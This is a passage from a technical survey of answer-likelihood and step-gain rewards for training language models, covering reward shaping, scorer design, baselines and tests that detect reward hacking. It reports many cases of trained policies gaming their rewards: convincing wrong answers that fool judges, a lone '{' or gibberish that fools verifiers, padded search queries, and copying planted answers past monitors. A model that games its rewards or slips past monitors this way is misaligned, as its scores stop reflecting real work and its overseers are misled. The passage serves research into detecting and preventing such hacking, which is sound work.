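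The mismatch goes away if the separate model is the one that will use the text. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) divides the work between a model that searches and a model that writes the answer. After each search, the writer answers from the evidence so far, and the searcher's reward is the change in the reward for that answer. A page therefore counts as useful if it helps the writer, much as a plan did in Gurung and Lapata's story-writing experiment. The drawback is that the writer must generate a full answer after every turn.

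### Potential-based shaping

Xie and colleagues claim that their turn rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The claim rests on potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to its reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a run of $T$ moves, the discounted extra rewards telescope:

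$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every run, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on the question, so every response to that question gets the same total bonus and the best policy doesn't change. The extra rewards can still help training by giving earlier feedback on each turn.

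For example, two runs with no discounting might both start from an answer likelihood of 0.05, with one ending at 0.90 and the other at 0.30. Their step gains would total 2.89 and 1.79. Setting the final potential to zero adds a closing term of 0.11 to the first run and 1.20 to the second, which brings both totals to 3.00. A policy can't raise this total by stating the answer early or by any other means.

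Xie and colleagues assume that the final potential is zero and write that subtracting a constant can always ensure this. But the two runs end with potentials of −0.11 and −1.20, and no single constant makes both zero. Each run needs its own closing term, and their pseudocode doesn't include one. Without it, a run's total reward still includes $\alpha\,[\Phi(S_K) - \Phi(S_0)]$, where $S_K$ is its final state, so the policy gets more reward for ending with a high answer likelihood. With $\alpha = 0.1$, raising the likelihood from 0.05 to 0.90 adds 0.29 to the reward, as much as 29 percentage points of accuracy. This may well help training, but it is an extra objective, and the policy can satisfy it with text that only gives away the answer.

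### Where the guarantee fails

A potential that changes during training isn't always a problem. If the teacher changes only between batches, the step rewards in each run still telescope, because one version of the teacher scores the whole run. The same holds for a current-policy scorer with a stop-gradient if the same weights score every point of a run. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues use the agent's own changing estimate of future reward as the potential.

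The guarantee fails if training compares totals from different versions of the policy or differentiates through the potential. Either would reward the policy for getting worse at answering from the question alone. The cancellation also breaks if the scorer changes partway through a run, because the score at the end of one turn no longer equals the score at the start of the next.

Normalising each turn separately breaks the guarantee even with a fixed scorer. Suppose two responses to a question both gain 3.0 nats in total:

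| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A: gain | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Response B: gain | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Response A: normalised by turn | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Response B: normalised by turn | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The totals were equal, but training now favors response B. Each turn's gains were divided by a different standard deviation, so small differences in turns 2 and 3 outweigh a larger difference in turn 1. Closing terms wouldn't restore the guarantee.

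The division can also remove the developer's control over how much the extra reward matters. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text-based game and gave them a bonus for predicting their next observation. The bonus was a difference between successive scores, so it could add at most 0.1 over a run, compared with 10 for completing the task. Agents trained with GRPO learned to predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks.

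When every attempt in a group fails, only small terms such as this bonus differ between attempts. If the bonus dominates those differences, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.01 affects training as strongly as one of 0.1. Wang tried 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the success rate ended at 1% or less each time. With only the division removed, the agent performed as well as one trained without the bonus.

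Wang's potential scored the policy's own predictions, which the original theorem doesn't allow, and an agent could raise it by staying somewhere predictable. Raising the likelihood of a correct answer is at least closer to the real task. IGPO always divides its step gains by their standard deviation and doesn't collapse this way, so amplifying a signal does serious harm only when the signal is bad. TIPS avoids group normalisation by using PPO.

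### Fooling a separate judge

Xie and colleagues' teacher ablation measured accuracy, not gaming. The best evidence on whether separation prevents gaming comes from models that judge answers.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics questions and judge its own answers without a reference answer, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. A hidden check compared each final answer with the correct one, but played no part in judging or training. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Other models then judged the same policy's answers. These are the shares of wrong answers they accepted:

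| Judge | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44 | 55 |

The policy had trained only against its own judge, so it can't have learned the particular weaknesses of the others. It had learned to write wrong answers that language models in general accept. Llama accepted the fewest, so using a judge from a different family gives some protection, but training a Qwen policy against a Llama judge still left the pass rate 0.40 above accuracy. Training against all three families at once made the policy better at getting wrong answers past Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in the reward.

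Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the policy answer with little reasoning. When the policy reasoned normally, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap was only 0.09. The danger is therefore greatest on questions the policy usually gets wrong, which are also where developers most want step rewards.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer did work. On a smaller sample, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution.

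### Fooling a verifier that has the reference answer

A reference answer doesn't necessarily protect a separate model either. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide whether a policy's answer matched the reference answer. During reinforcement learning, this model checked only answers that a rule-based program had rejected. GPT-4o regularly graded a sample of responses as an independent check.

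After about 450 training iterations, the trained verifier's reward rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's grades. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish, and its accuracy later collapsed. Even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6% on six mathematics tests, against 55.0% with the rule-based program alone. Before its special training, the same verifier was worse at classifying answers, but it produced a better policy, which averaged 57.3% and didn't exploit it. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will work as a reward.

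In a separate attack test, however, answers made of empty symbols fooled the untrained verifier 24% of the time and the trained one 30% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the untrained verifier's flaw. Another group's verifier, which outputs a verdict without reasoning, resisted nearly all the attacks, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's during training. The policies in *NOVER* also exploited a separate verifier.

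### Judging an answer and scoring one

These failures don't transfer directly to answer-likelihood rewards, because the models have different inputs and produce different outputs:

| | Judge without a reference | Verifier with a reference | Answer-likelihood scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy's final answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has the reference answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output | Verdict | Verdict | Probability of the reference answer |
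| Text that can earn undeserved reward | A convincing wrong answer | A lone symbol or gibberish | An unsupported statement of the right answer |

Suppose the reference answer is 6 and the policy writes a persuasive argument for 7. A judge might accept it, but a likelihood scorer should assign 6 a lower probability, and so give a lower reward, the more persuasive the argument is. Writing a lone "{" as the final answer doesn't help the policy, because the training code replaces it with the reference answer. The scorer also writes no reasoning that the policy could steer, which makes it more like the verifier that resisted attack.

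A separate model still reads the policy's reasoning, so it offers little more protection than a frozen copy does against a policy that states the answer early. Zhou's results suggest that other faults could transfer as well, such as an invalid argument that raises the right answer's likelihood under several model families.

Judges become reliable when they can solve the problem independently, but this remedy is also hard to reuse for likelihood scorers. A scorer that can solve the problem already gives the reference answer a high probability before the first step, so there is almost no step gain left to reward.

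## Changing what the scorer sees and what is subtracted

When a scorer already assigns the answer a high likelihood, developers can hide the question from it or subtract the likelihood it would have assigned anyway. They can also limit the reward for a single step. All of these controls work with a current, frozen, lagged or separate scorer.

### When the reasoning makes no difference

*BOW* contains a theorem about scorers that see both the question $q$ and the reasoning $z$. It assumes an ideal scorer, whose probabilities are the true ones given everything it reads. The proof has three steps:

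1. The policy writes $z$ from $q$ without seeing the answer $a$. Once the scorer knows $q$, the reasoning therefore carries no further information about $a$, so $P(a \mid q, z) = P(a \mid q)$.
2. The log reward is then $\log P(a \mid q)$ for every piece of reasoning. Call this constant $c$.
3. A constant reward gives a reasoning term of zero on average, because the probabilities of all possible reasoning always add up to 1:

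$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[c\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid q)\big] = c\,\nabla \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid q) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

For example, an ideal scorer asked for 17 × 23 gives 391 a probability of 1 before it reads any working, so good and bad working get the same reward.

Real scorers are not ideal, so written working can help them even when it adds no information. The theorem describes a limit that a scorer approaches as it gets stronger or memorises the answers. It doesn't apply to pages from a search engine, because those add information that the question lacks.

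### Hiding the text from the scorer

*BOW* addresses the problem by letting the scorer read only the reasoning. The policy reads a passage of narrative text and writes about what the next word could be. A frozen copy of Llama 3.1 8B then reads that reasoning without the passage, and the reward is the probability it gives to the true next word. Information in the passage that helps the prediction can therefore raise the reward only if the policy writes it down.

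With this reward alone, the policy sometimes just listed a few candidate words or stated its top candidate in slightly longer prose. The full method therefore subtracts a breadth penalty from the reward. The penalty is 0.1 times the sum, over all words, of how far the scorer's probability for the word given the reasoning differs from its probability given the passage.

In an invented example, a passage describes a hospital worker, and the next word is "nurse" 50% of the time, "doctor" 30% and "technician" 20%. Neutral reasoning leads the scorer to assign exactly these probabilities, for an average reward of 0.38. Reasoning that names only "nurse" shifts them to 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 and raises the average reward to 0.488. The absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to 0.90, and the penalty is a tenth of that, which lowers the reward to 0.398. The penalty therefore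 removes most, but not all, of the incentive to name one word.

These results, in per cent, are for a policy trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The second row is a comparison method that rewards the rise in the next word's log-probability under a frozen scorer that is also given the passage.

| Training | Ten reasoning tests, average accuracy | Ambiguous references handled correctly | Ambiguous words given only one meaning |
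|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 36.1 | 48.2 |
| Scorer sees passage and reasoning | 69.6 | 15.4 | 61.1 |
| Scorer sees reasoning only | 69.7 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Reasoning only, with breadth penalty | 70.8 | 78.9 | 31.9 |

Hiding the passage from the scorer made almost no difference to general accuracy with this policy. With a Llama policy, it raised the average from 66.9% to 68.2%. The effect on ambiguity is much larger and fits the idea that a scorer that sees the passage encourages the policy to argue for one favourite answer.

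But the second and third rows also differ in other ways. The comparison method used a log reward and scored with the untrained Qwen policy, while *BOW* used a probability reward, a Llama scorer and a high temperature that flattened the scorer's probabilities. Replacing the Llama scorer with Qwen raised the average on the ten reasoning tests by 0.9 points, so general accuracy doesn't depend on using Llama, but that check didn't cover the ambiguity tests.

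Human judges also compared the reasoning for 150 passages, with ties allowed. They chose the version with the breadth penalty as the most comprehensive 83% of the time, and the version without it 52% of the time. When asked which description best matched the word they expected, they chose the version with the penalty 41% of the time and the version without it 81% of the time. Hiding the passage without adding the penalty therefore left the policy prone to naming an answer.

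### Answering from the reasoning alone

Hiding the question from the scorer is an older idea. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), the policy reads the question and writes a short chain of reasoning. The code then removes the question, and the same policy predicts the answer from the reasoning alone, in both training and testing. "Markovian" means that the next output depends only on the current state, which here is the reasoning.

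The reward is the log-likelihood of the answer under the current policy, minus a baseline, which is the same quantity for reasoning that the untrained model wrote and scored. But each batch contains copies of a single question and shares one baseline, so group normalisation cancels it, as it does in RLP.

These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

| Test | Untrained | Trained, question hidden | Trained, question visible |
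|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science, multiple choice) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU (broad exam, multiple choice) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Average | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

The restriction lowers accuracy by 3.6 points on average, but by 6.2 on GSM8K and 13.2 on MMLU. The improvement over the untrained model is less informative, because the untrained model scores 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of the improvement must therefore come from learning how to answer in this setup.

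Viteri and colleagues include the answer term in the gradient. Without it, GSM8K accuracy rose to 62.2%, nearly matching the unrestricted version, but accuracy fell to 81.0% on the addition problems and 46.6% on MMLU.

They then tested how much each trained model relied on its reasoning by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end, at five levels of severity. On a task of continuing Wikipedia articles, the log-probability of the true text fell by 0.24 nats more in the restricted model than in the unrestricted one when they corrupted 20% of the reasoning, and by 0.98 nats more at 100%. On questions, the restricted model lost more accuracy than the unrestricted one, by an average of 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On the addition problems, it lost 1.5 points less.

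Most of this follows from the design. A model that can't see the question has nothing else to use when its reasoning is damaged, while the other model can go back to the question. The tests confirm that the restricted model gets its answer from the reasoning, but they don't show that the reasoning is sound.

### What hiding the question leaves open

Hiding the question prevents the scorer from using it to recall a memorised answer while ignoring the reasoning. It also discourages reasoning collapse, because an empty chain gives the scorer almost no information about the answer. But the policy can make memorised recall possible again by copying the question into its reasoning. *BOW* explicitly allows the policy to restate its context. The length limits in Viteri and colleagues' experiments, 50 to 150 tokens for the question sets, restrict copying but don't rule it out for short questions.

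A step that only states "The answer is 204" still earns reward when the question is hidden from the scorer, and it may earn more in absolute terms. If the reference answer has a likelihood of 0.05 after the question, the total gain is at most 3.0 nats. With the question hidden, the starting likelihood might be 0.0001, which raises the limit to 9.2 nats.

One of Viteri and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to tell from the reward which part of the output produced it. The question is how much more the largest frog weighs than the smallest. The trained policy restates the two facts it needs, divides 120 by 10 to get 12, subtracts 12 from 120, and ends by stating the answer, 108. The working is correct, but the last sentence alone would have made 108 likely.

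Viteri and colleagues also found that, as training progressed, Llama's reasoning on GSM8K made the reference answers more likely for Mistral, Phi and even GPT-2, a small and much older model. They conclude that the reasoning is in ordinary language rather than a private code, which GPT-2 could hardly decode. That is reasonable, but GPT-2 can copy an answer stated in the reasoning as easily as any other model. They concede that the policy could work out the answer while reading the question and write the reasoning afterwards, but think this unlikely because of the KL penalty and the limit on length.

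Neither method scores individual steps. Scoring them with the question hidden would create a new distortion, because the scorer wouldn't have the question until the policy restated it. If the restatement raised the answer likelihood from 0.0001 to 0.05 and the rest of the solution raised it to 0.90, the restatement would get 6.2 of the 9.1 nats of reward. A developer could avoid this by counting reward only after the restatement, but the scorer would then effectively have the question again.

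### Subtracting the effect of random documents

*IG-Search* still shows the scorer the question but changes what the training code subtracts. Its agent repeatedly thinks, sends a search query, reads the documents and writes a short summary of them. After each search, the current policy scores the reference answer. It then scores the answer three more times, each time replacing the documents and summary with those from another question in the batch. The reward is the first score minus the average of the other three, measured per answer token.

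A worked example in the paper asks who was the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The reference answer is Maximilian Wundt.

| | Real documents | Random documents | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1: who founded the field | −2.07 | −3.59 | 1.52 |
| Search 2: Wilhelm Wundt's father | −0.41 | −1.15 | 0.74 |

An ordinary step gain for the second search would be 1.66, the rise from −2.07 to −0.41. But the score still rises to −1.15 when random documents replace the real ones. So 0.92 of the gain comes from things like the agent's new thought and the words of its query, and 0.74 comes from what the search returned and the agent's summary of it. If the agent wrote the answer in a thought or a query, the answer would appear in both versions, and its effect would mostly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

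The summary is a possible loophole, because the agent writes it and it appears only in the real version. However, training applies this reward only to the tokens of the query, so it doesn't directly reinforce a summary that states the answer. Keeping the agent's own summary in both versions, which would close the loophole, gave almost the same accuracy. These are average exact-match scores on seven question sets for a 3-billion-parameter model:

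| Version | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.0 |
| Random documents, but the agent's own summary kept | 42.8 |
| Lowest-ranked documents for the same query | 41.4 |
| Nothing in place of the documents | 40.3 |
| No search reward at all | 40.3 |

In *IG-Search*, subtracting the score for an empty context was no better than having no search reward. The paper's explanation is that an empty context is also shorter and differently structured, so the difference measures more than the value of the documents. The baseline matters because *IG-Search* adds its search reward after group normalisation, so no later step would cancel a poor baseline.

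The subtraction doesn't correct the reward when the agent has already memorised the answer. When the agent looked up the capital of France, Paris scored −0.15 with the real documents and −0.28 with random ones, so the reward for a sensible search was only 0.13. When it looked up the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, 1889 scored −0.42 with the real documents and −0.18 with random ones, so the reward was −0.24. The agent already knew the year, and the page made it less certain by also mentioning 1887. The method therefore ignores any reward between −0.5 and 0.5. Without this rule, accuracy fell to 41.6%.

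The agent also gamed the reward in two ways unrelated to the baseline. At first every token of the query got the full reward, so the agent wrote needlessly long queries to collect more. Dividing the reward by the query's length stopped this. Without the division, accuracy was 40.8%. With penalties at full strength, the agent learned to avoid searching. Its average number of searches fell towards 1.0, compared with about 1.85 in the full method, and accuracy fell to 39.1%, lower than with no search reward at all. The full method keeps only a tenth of each penalty.

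A search can still earn the full reward by luck. In the Wundt example, the first search was only for the field's founder, but it earned twice as much as the second because the page it returned happened to name Wundt's father.

### Subtracting the strongest shortcut

Random documents are a weak opponent. *Dr. Free* subtracts the score from the best shortcut available instead. It trains a model to write questions for a search agent, so the reward judges a question and not a step of reasoning. The question writer receives a chain of linked facts, with a passage about each, and has to write a question that requires the whole chain. If $\ell(c)$ is the reference answer's log-probability per token given the question and context $c$, the gain is

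$$g = \ell(\text{all passages}) - \max_{b \in B} \ell(b)$$

The set $B$ contains an empty context, the first passage alone, the results of a single search, and each of the other passages alone. The reward is zero when the gain is negative, and a smooth cap keeps the reward below 3.

For a chain leading from Lake Ontario to the Saint Lawrence River, the full evidence scored 1.42 nats per token higher than the best shortcut when the first passage was excluded from the shortcuts, which would have given a reward of about 1.32. The first passage alone scored 0.95 higher than the full evidence, so including it made the gain −0.95 and the reward zero. In another case, adding the single passages to the shortcuts changed the gain from +9.75 to −0.12.

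These are the average exact-match scores of search agents trained on the resulting questions, for a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Reward for the question writer | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| All shortcuts subtracted | 37.5 |
| Single search left out | 36.0 |
| Empty context left out | 33.0 |
| Single passages left out | 32.1 |
| First passage left out | 31.6 |
| Question difficulty instead | 34.3 |
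| No training | 30.6 |

Failing to check for even one shortcut can lower performance more than switching to a reward for difficulty, as happened with three of the incomplete versions. The question writer probably shifts towards whichever shortcut the reward doesn't check. Most of these drops are too large to be noise, since three repeated runs of the full method differed by only about a point.

GPT-4o then tried to answer 100 questions from each method with part of the evidence missing. For the method trained for difficulty, it answered 51% of the questions when given a single passage and 48% when given none. For *Dr. Free*, both figures were 5%. This is good evidence that the reward works against the shortcuts on its list, and GPT-4o was a different model from the scorer. But the test used the same kinds of shortcut as the reward, so it can't reveal one that the list omits.

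The baseline didn't remove the need to refresh the scorer either. In a run of *Dr. Free* that kept the original scorer for a second round, the agent's reward was higher on its training questions but fell from 0.363 to 0.243 on held-out questions. With the refreshed scorer, the held-out reward hardly changed. The paper suggests that the question writer had learned to produce questions easy for the old scorer.

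Shortcuts are harder to choose for written reasoning. Suppose the likelihood of 204 is 0.90 after a full solution and 0.89 after only its last line, "The answer is 204". Subtracting the strongest shortcut would leave almost no reward for a bare answer, but also almost none for a complete and valid derivation that ends with the same line.

### Limiting what a step can earn

TIPS lacks a closing term. Adding one would cancel everything a policy could gain by stating the answer, but it would also cancel the total reward for real progress. Milder limits still reward progress but restrict the size or source of the reward.

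*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts improvements instead of measuring their size. It trains models on open-ended writing, with a reference response in place of a short answer. A step of the policy's thinking counts if it contains a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and makes the reference response more likely. If $n$ steps count, the reward is $\tanh(n/\tau)$, which rises quickly and then levels off near 1. This reward is combined with a second one, the share of the other responses in the group that make the reference less likely.

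Counting removes the extra reward for a sudden large jump. In the earlier pair of traces with equal total gains, the early trace would score 1 and the gradual one 3, if every step contained one of the phrases. With $\tau = 2$, their rewards would be 0.46 and 0.91.

Jiang and colleagues say that counting prevents the policy from exploiting small fluctuations in probability. It seems more likely to encourage this, since a rise of 0.001 counts as much as a rise of 3. Ten empty reflections, each with an even chance of raising the likelihood, would produce about five that count, for a reward of about 0.99. Falls are not penalized, so a policy could also make a false claim, retract it with "wait", and be rewarded for the recovery. The reward levels off, but this limits such gains only after the first few steps.

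OPERA raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on five tests from 18.5 to 41.0. That gain also reflects supervised training on 20,000 reasoning traces, so it doesn't show how much the counting contributed.

The leak penalty in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* limits the gain from a rewritten question. That limit suits a rewriter, which is supposed to leave the solving to another model. A limit on a solution's total gain would penalize good solutions, because a solution is supposed to make the answer predictable.

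A limit on each step would have a different weakness, because a policy could spread the gain over several steps. Suppose the training code penalizes any step that makes a one-token answer more than ten times as likely. Writing "The answer is 204" raises the likelihood from 0.05 to 0.95, a factor of 19, and is penalized. A policy that first writes "It is probably 204", reaching 0.30, and then confirms it stays under the limit both times, with factors of 6 and 3.2. The limit would also penalize the step that introduced Vieta's formulas in PACR's example, which gained 4.83 nats, a factor of about 125.

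Direct Reasoning Optimization (DRO) adds rubric gates, which require a response to meet written criteria before it can earn a likelihood reward. A gate could block a bare answer if the rubric requires a derivation and the judge applies it correctly. The DRO paper acknowledges that flawed reasoning can still raise the likelihood of the reference answer, so flaws the rubric doesn't cover can still be rewarded. A gate also brings back a judge that reads the policy's text, and policies have learned to fool such judges.

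## Testing whether the gain came from reasoning

None of the controls described so far guarantees that a higher reward comes from better reasoning, so a developer has to check. Researchers designed most of the existing checks for other kinds of reward. Several also work for answer likelihoods, but at least one would give misleading results if used unchanged.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turn this into a measurement. They cut a response at several points, close its thinking section and make the policy answer at once. In mathematics they sample five answers at each cut and average the reward that training would have paid for them. They then plot this average against the share of the reasoning kept, and the area under the curve is the truncation score.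 (They call the method TRACE, but it has nothing to do with Tao and colleagues' method for search agents.)

Suppose the reasoning is cut off at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. A policy that needs its reasoning to reach the answer might get rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, so the area under its reward curve is 0.275. A policy that already has the answer might get 0.8 at the first cut and 1.0 at every later one, for an area of 0.975. A response counts as cheating if its area is above the starting policy's average.

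The researchers planted loopholes for the tests. In mathematics, they either put the correct answer before the question, where it looked like a problem number, or made the checker accept any negative number. To label a response, they checked whether the policy failed when given a wrong hint, or whether its answer failed under the repaired checker.

The evaluation compared the truncation score with a monitor, a separate language model that reads the reasoning and judges whether it is genuine. Both were graded on their F1 score for detecting cheating, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Once a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy had learned to copy the disguised answer, the truncation score reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter monitor. In coding, the truncation score had an F1 of about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor was below 0.1.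 Response length and distance from the starting model didn't separate cheating policies from honest ones.

The method also did well on the negative-number loophole, where a policy could write ordinary working and then add a minus sign. A monitor had little to find in the text, but the policy's answers were already negative when it was forced to answer early.

Wang and colleagues also report that the score can uncover unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two clusters by score and prompted a language model to describe the difference, and the model identified the disguised answers. But they had already stated in the prompt that cheating cases typically had hints at the start of the question, so this is weak evidence that the method can find unknown loopholes.

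A discounted step-gain reward conflicts with this test. Its total is partly an area under a similar curve, so training rewards the policy for becoming certain early, which is a warning sign under the truncation score.

### Confidence along the trace

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, follow confidence instead of reward. Their framework, ConfLens, splits the reasoning into steps, measures after each step how strongly the policy favours an answer, and takes the area under that curve. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

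- An explicit hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the correct answer.
- An implicit hint, which in mathematics was the answer disguised as the question's number. The policy learned to use it during training.
- A biased checker that also accepted any number divisible by 5.

The mathematics questions, 20,194 for training and 5,799 for testing, came from Big-Math-Verified and were filtered for difficulty. There were also 800 coding questions about what short programs do.

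They tried several measures of confidence. The table gives the chance that a random shortcut response has a larger area than a random faithful one, for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Confidence measure | Explicit hint | Implicit hint | Biased checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the reference answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
| Agreement among eight sampled answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
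| Confidence the model states as a number | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |
| Concentration of the next-token distribution | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |

The first row is the per-token answer likelihood, so a developer who trains on step gains already has this curve for every response. It was the best detector of implicit hints but was almost always wrong about the biased checker. With that checker, the shortcut led to a wrong answer, such as 15 when the reference answer was 16, so the likelihood of 16 stayed low. This failure matters less for policies trained on answer likelihood, because that training gives little reward for moving towards a wrong answer.

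The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own measure, the Distributional Answer Commitment Score. They force an answer and compute the negative entropy of the distribution over the next token:

$$C = \sum_{i} p(i)\,\log p(i)$$

$C$ is zero when one token has all the probability and falls as the probability spreads out. Computing it takes only one pass per step and no reference answer, but it covers only the first token of the answer. If the tokeniser splits numbers into digits, a policy that puts nearly all its probability on answers starting with 2 gets about the same $C$ as one that puts nearly all of it on 204.

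With this measure, ConfLens detected implicit hints in mathematics with an F1 of 0.904, compared with 0.902 for the truncation score and 0.622 for a GPT-4o monitor. In coding, ConfLens scored 0.748, the truncation score 0.658 and the monitor 0.384. ConfLens took 0.35 seconds per mathematics question, and the truncation score took 3.82. But Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on labelled validation examples, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut wouldn't have. Detection was also harder at checkpoints where the policy had only begun to use the shortcut.

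### Easy questions and late shortcuts

Confidence also rises early when a question is easy, so the area alone can't distinguish an easy question from cheating. To tell the two apart, Zhang and colleagues label each response by removing the hint and asking again, or by regrading the answer with the unbiased checker. A response counts as a shortcut only if it passes with the hint or loophole and fails without it. If a policy solves an easy question right away, it passes both times, so its response counts as faithful.

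This test shows whether the final answer depended on the shortcut, which is not quite the same as whether the reasoning was sound. In one of the paper's examples, 93 students each take mathematics, a language or both, with 70 in mathematics and 54 in a language. The question is how many take only mathematics. With the hint, the policy correctly works out that 31 take both and 39 take only mathematics. Without it, the policy derives 39 again but then switches to 28, citing "typical problem constraints". The rule therefore counts the sound derivation of 39 as a shortcut.

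Training with an answer-likelihood reward usually involves no hint to remove, so the nearest equivalent test is to change the numbers in a training question and compute the new answer. The policy should still succeed if it can solve the problem, but fail if it only memorised the old answer.

An early rise can indicate a long-winded policy as well as cheating. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measures how much of a correct response was unnecessary by finding the earliest point at which a forced answer is correct. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the trained and starting policies on clean questions to see how much overthinking has inflated the score. They also warn that the method works poorly on multiple-choice questions and sets the threshold too high if the starting policy already cheats.

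Shortcuts also don't always produce early confidence. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) gave a reasoning model misleading cues and tracked the probability of the wrong answer they suggested. That probability typically reached 0.5 about 35% of the way through the reasoning when the cue was false evidence, but 72% of the way through when the cue only named an answer. The paper had no matching responses without cues, so some of the late rise may happen without a cue. Even so, a low area under the curve doesn't rule out that a hint decided the answer.

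### The self-internalization gap

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign that training had stopped helping. They trained policies to answer medical and science questions. A model called the training verifier graded each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, graded responses with the same rubrics.

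The self-internalization gap compares the policy with a version of itself that can read the rubric. With the rubric $C$ in the prompt, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 questions. It then scores every response twice, without the rubric and with it:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, C)}\big[\ell_\theta(o \mid x) - \ell_\theta(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question and $\ell_\theta$ is the log-probability per token. A response that averages −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it contributes −0.3. The expected gap is at most zero, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without the rubric as it would with it.

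In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier, the gap stopped closing partway through training, at about the time the panel's reward peaked, but the training reward kept rising to the end. On HealthBench, an outside medical test, the policy trained with the weak verifier also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping where the gap was smallest would have left the panel's reward at most 0.13% below its best for any of three model sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below if training had stopped where the training reward was highest.

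The gap could also close if the rubric-reading version got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with the weak verifier, where the panel's rating of that version stayed high and stable. Longer responses don't explain the pattern either, since length grew most in the runs where the gap stalled. Each configuration had only one training run, though.

Even a closing gap doesn't guarantee quality. With the strong verifier on medical questions, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of questions. The trained policy covered more points but was wordier and made more factual errors. The gap reflected only what the rubric measured, so it missed problems the rubric left out.

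Replacing the rubric with the reference answer would make the test misleading. The gap would then close as the policy learned to write like someone who already knows the answer, which also happens when it learns to give the answer away. A description of sound reasoning for each question would be safer to put in the prompt.

### When the true reward is known exactly

These studies all have to approximate the quality they care about. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute it. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and the policy being trained has to explain each decision by citing the features behind it. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so the program can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The true reward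 is an F1 score for the cited features, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on flawed versions of this checker while the exact one scored every response in the background. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. If three features matter and the policy cites eight, including those three, the set is sufficient and the flawed checker gives full marks. But only three of the eight citations are relevant, so the true F1 is 0.55.

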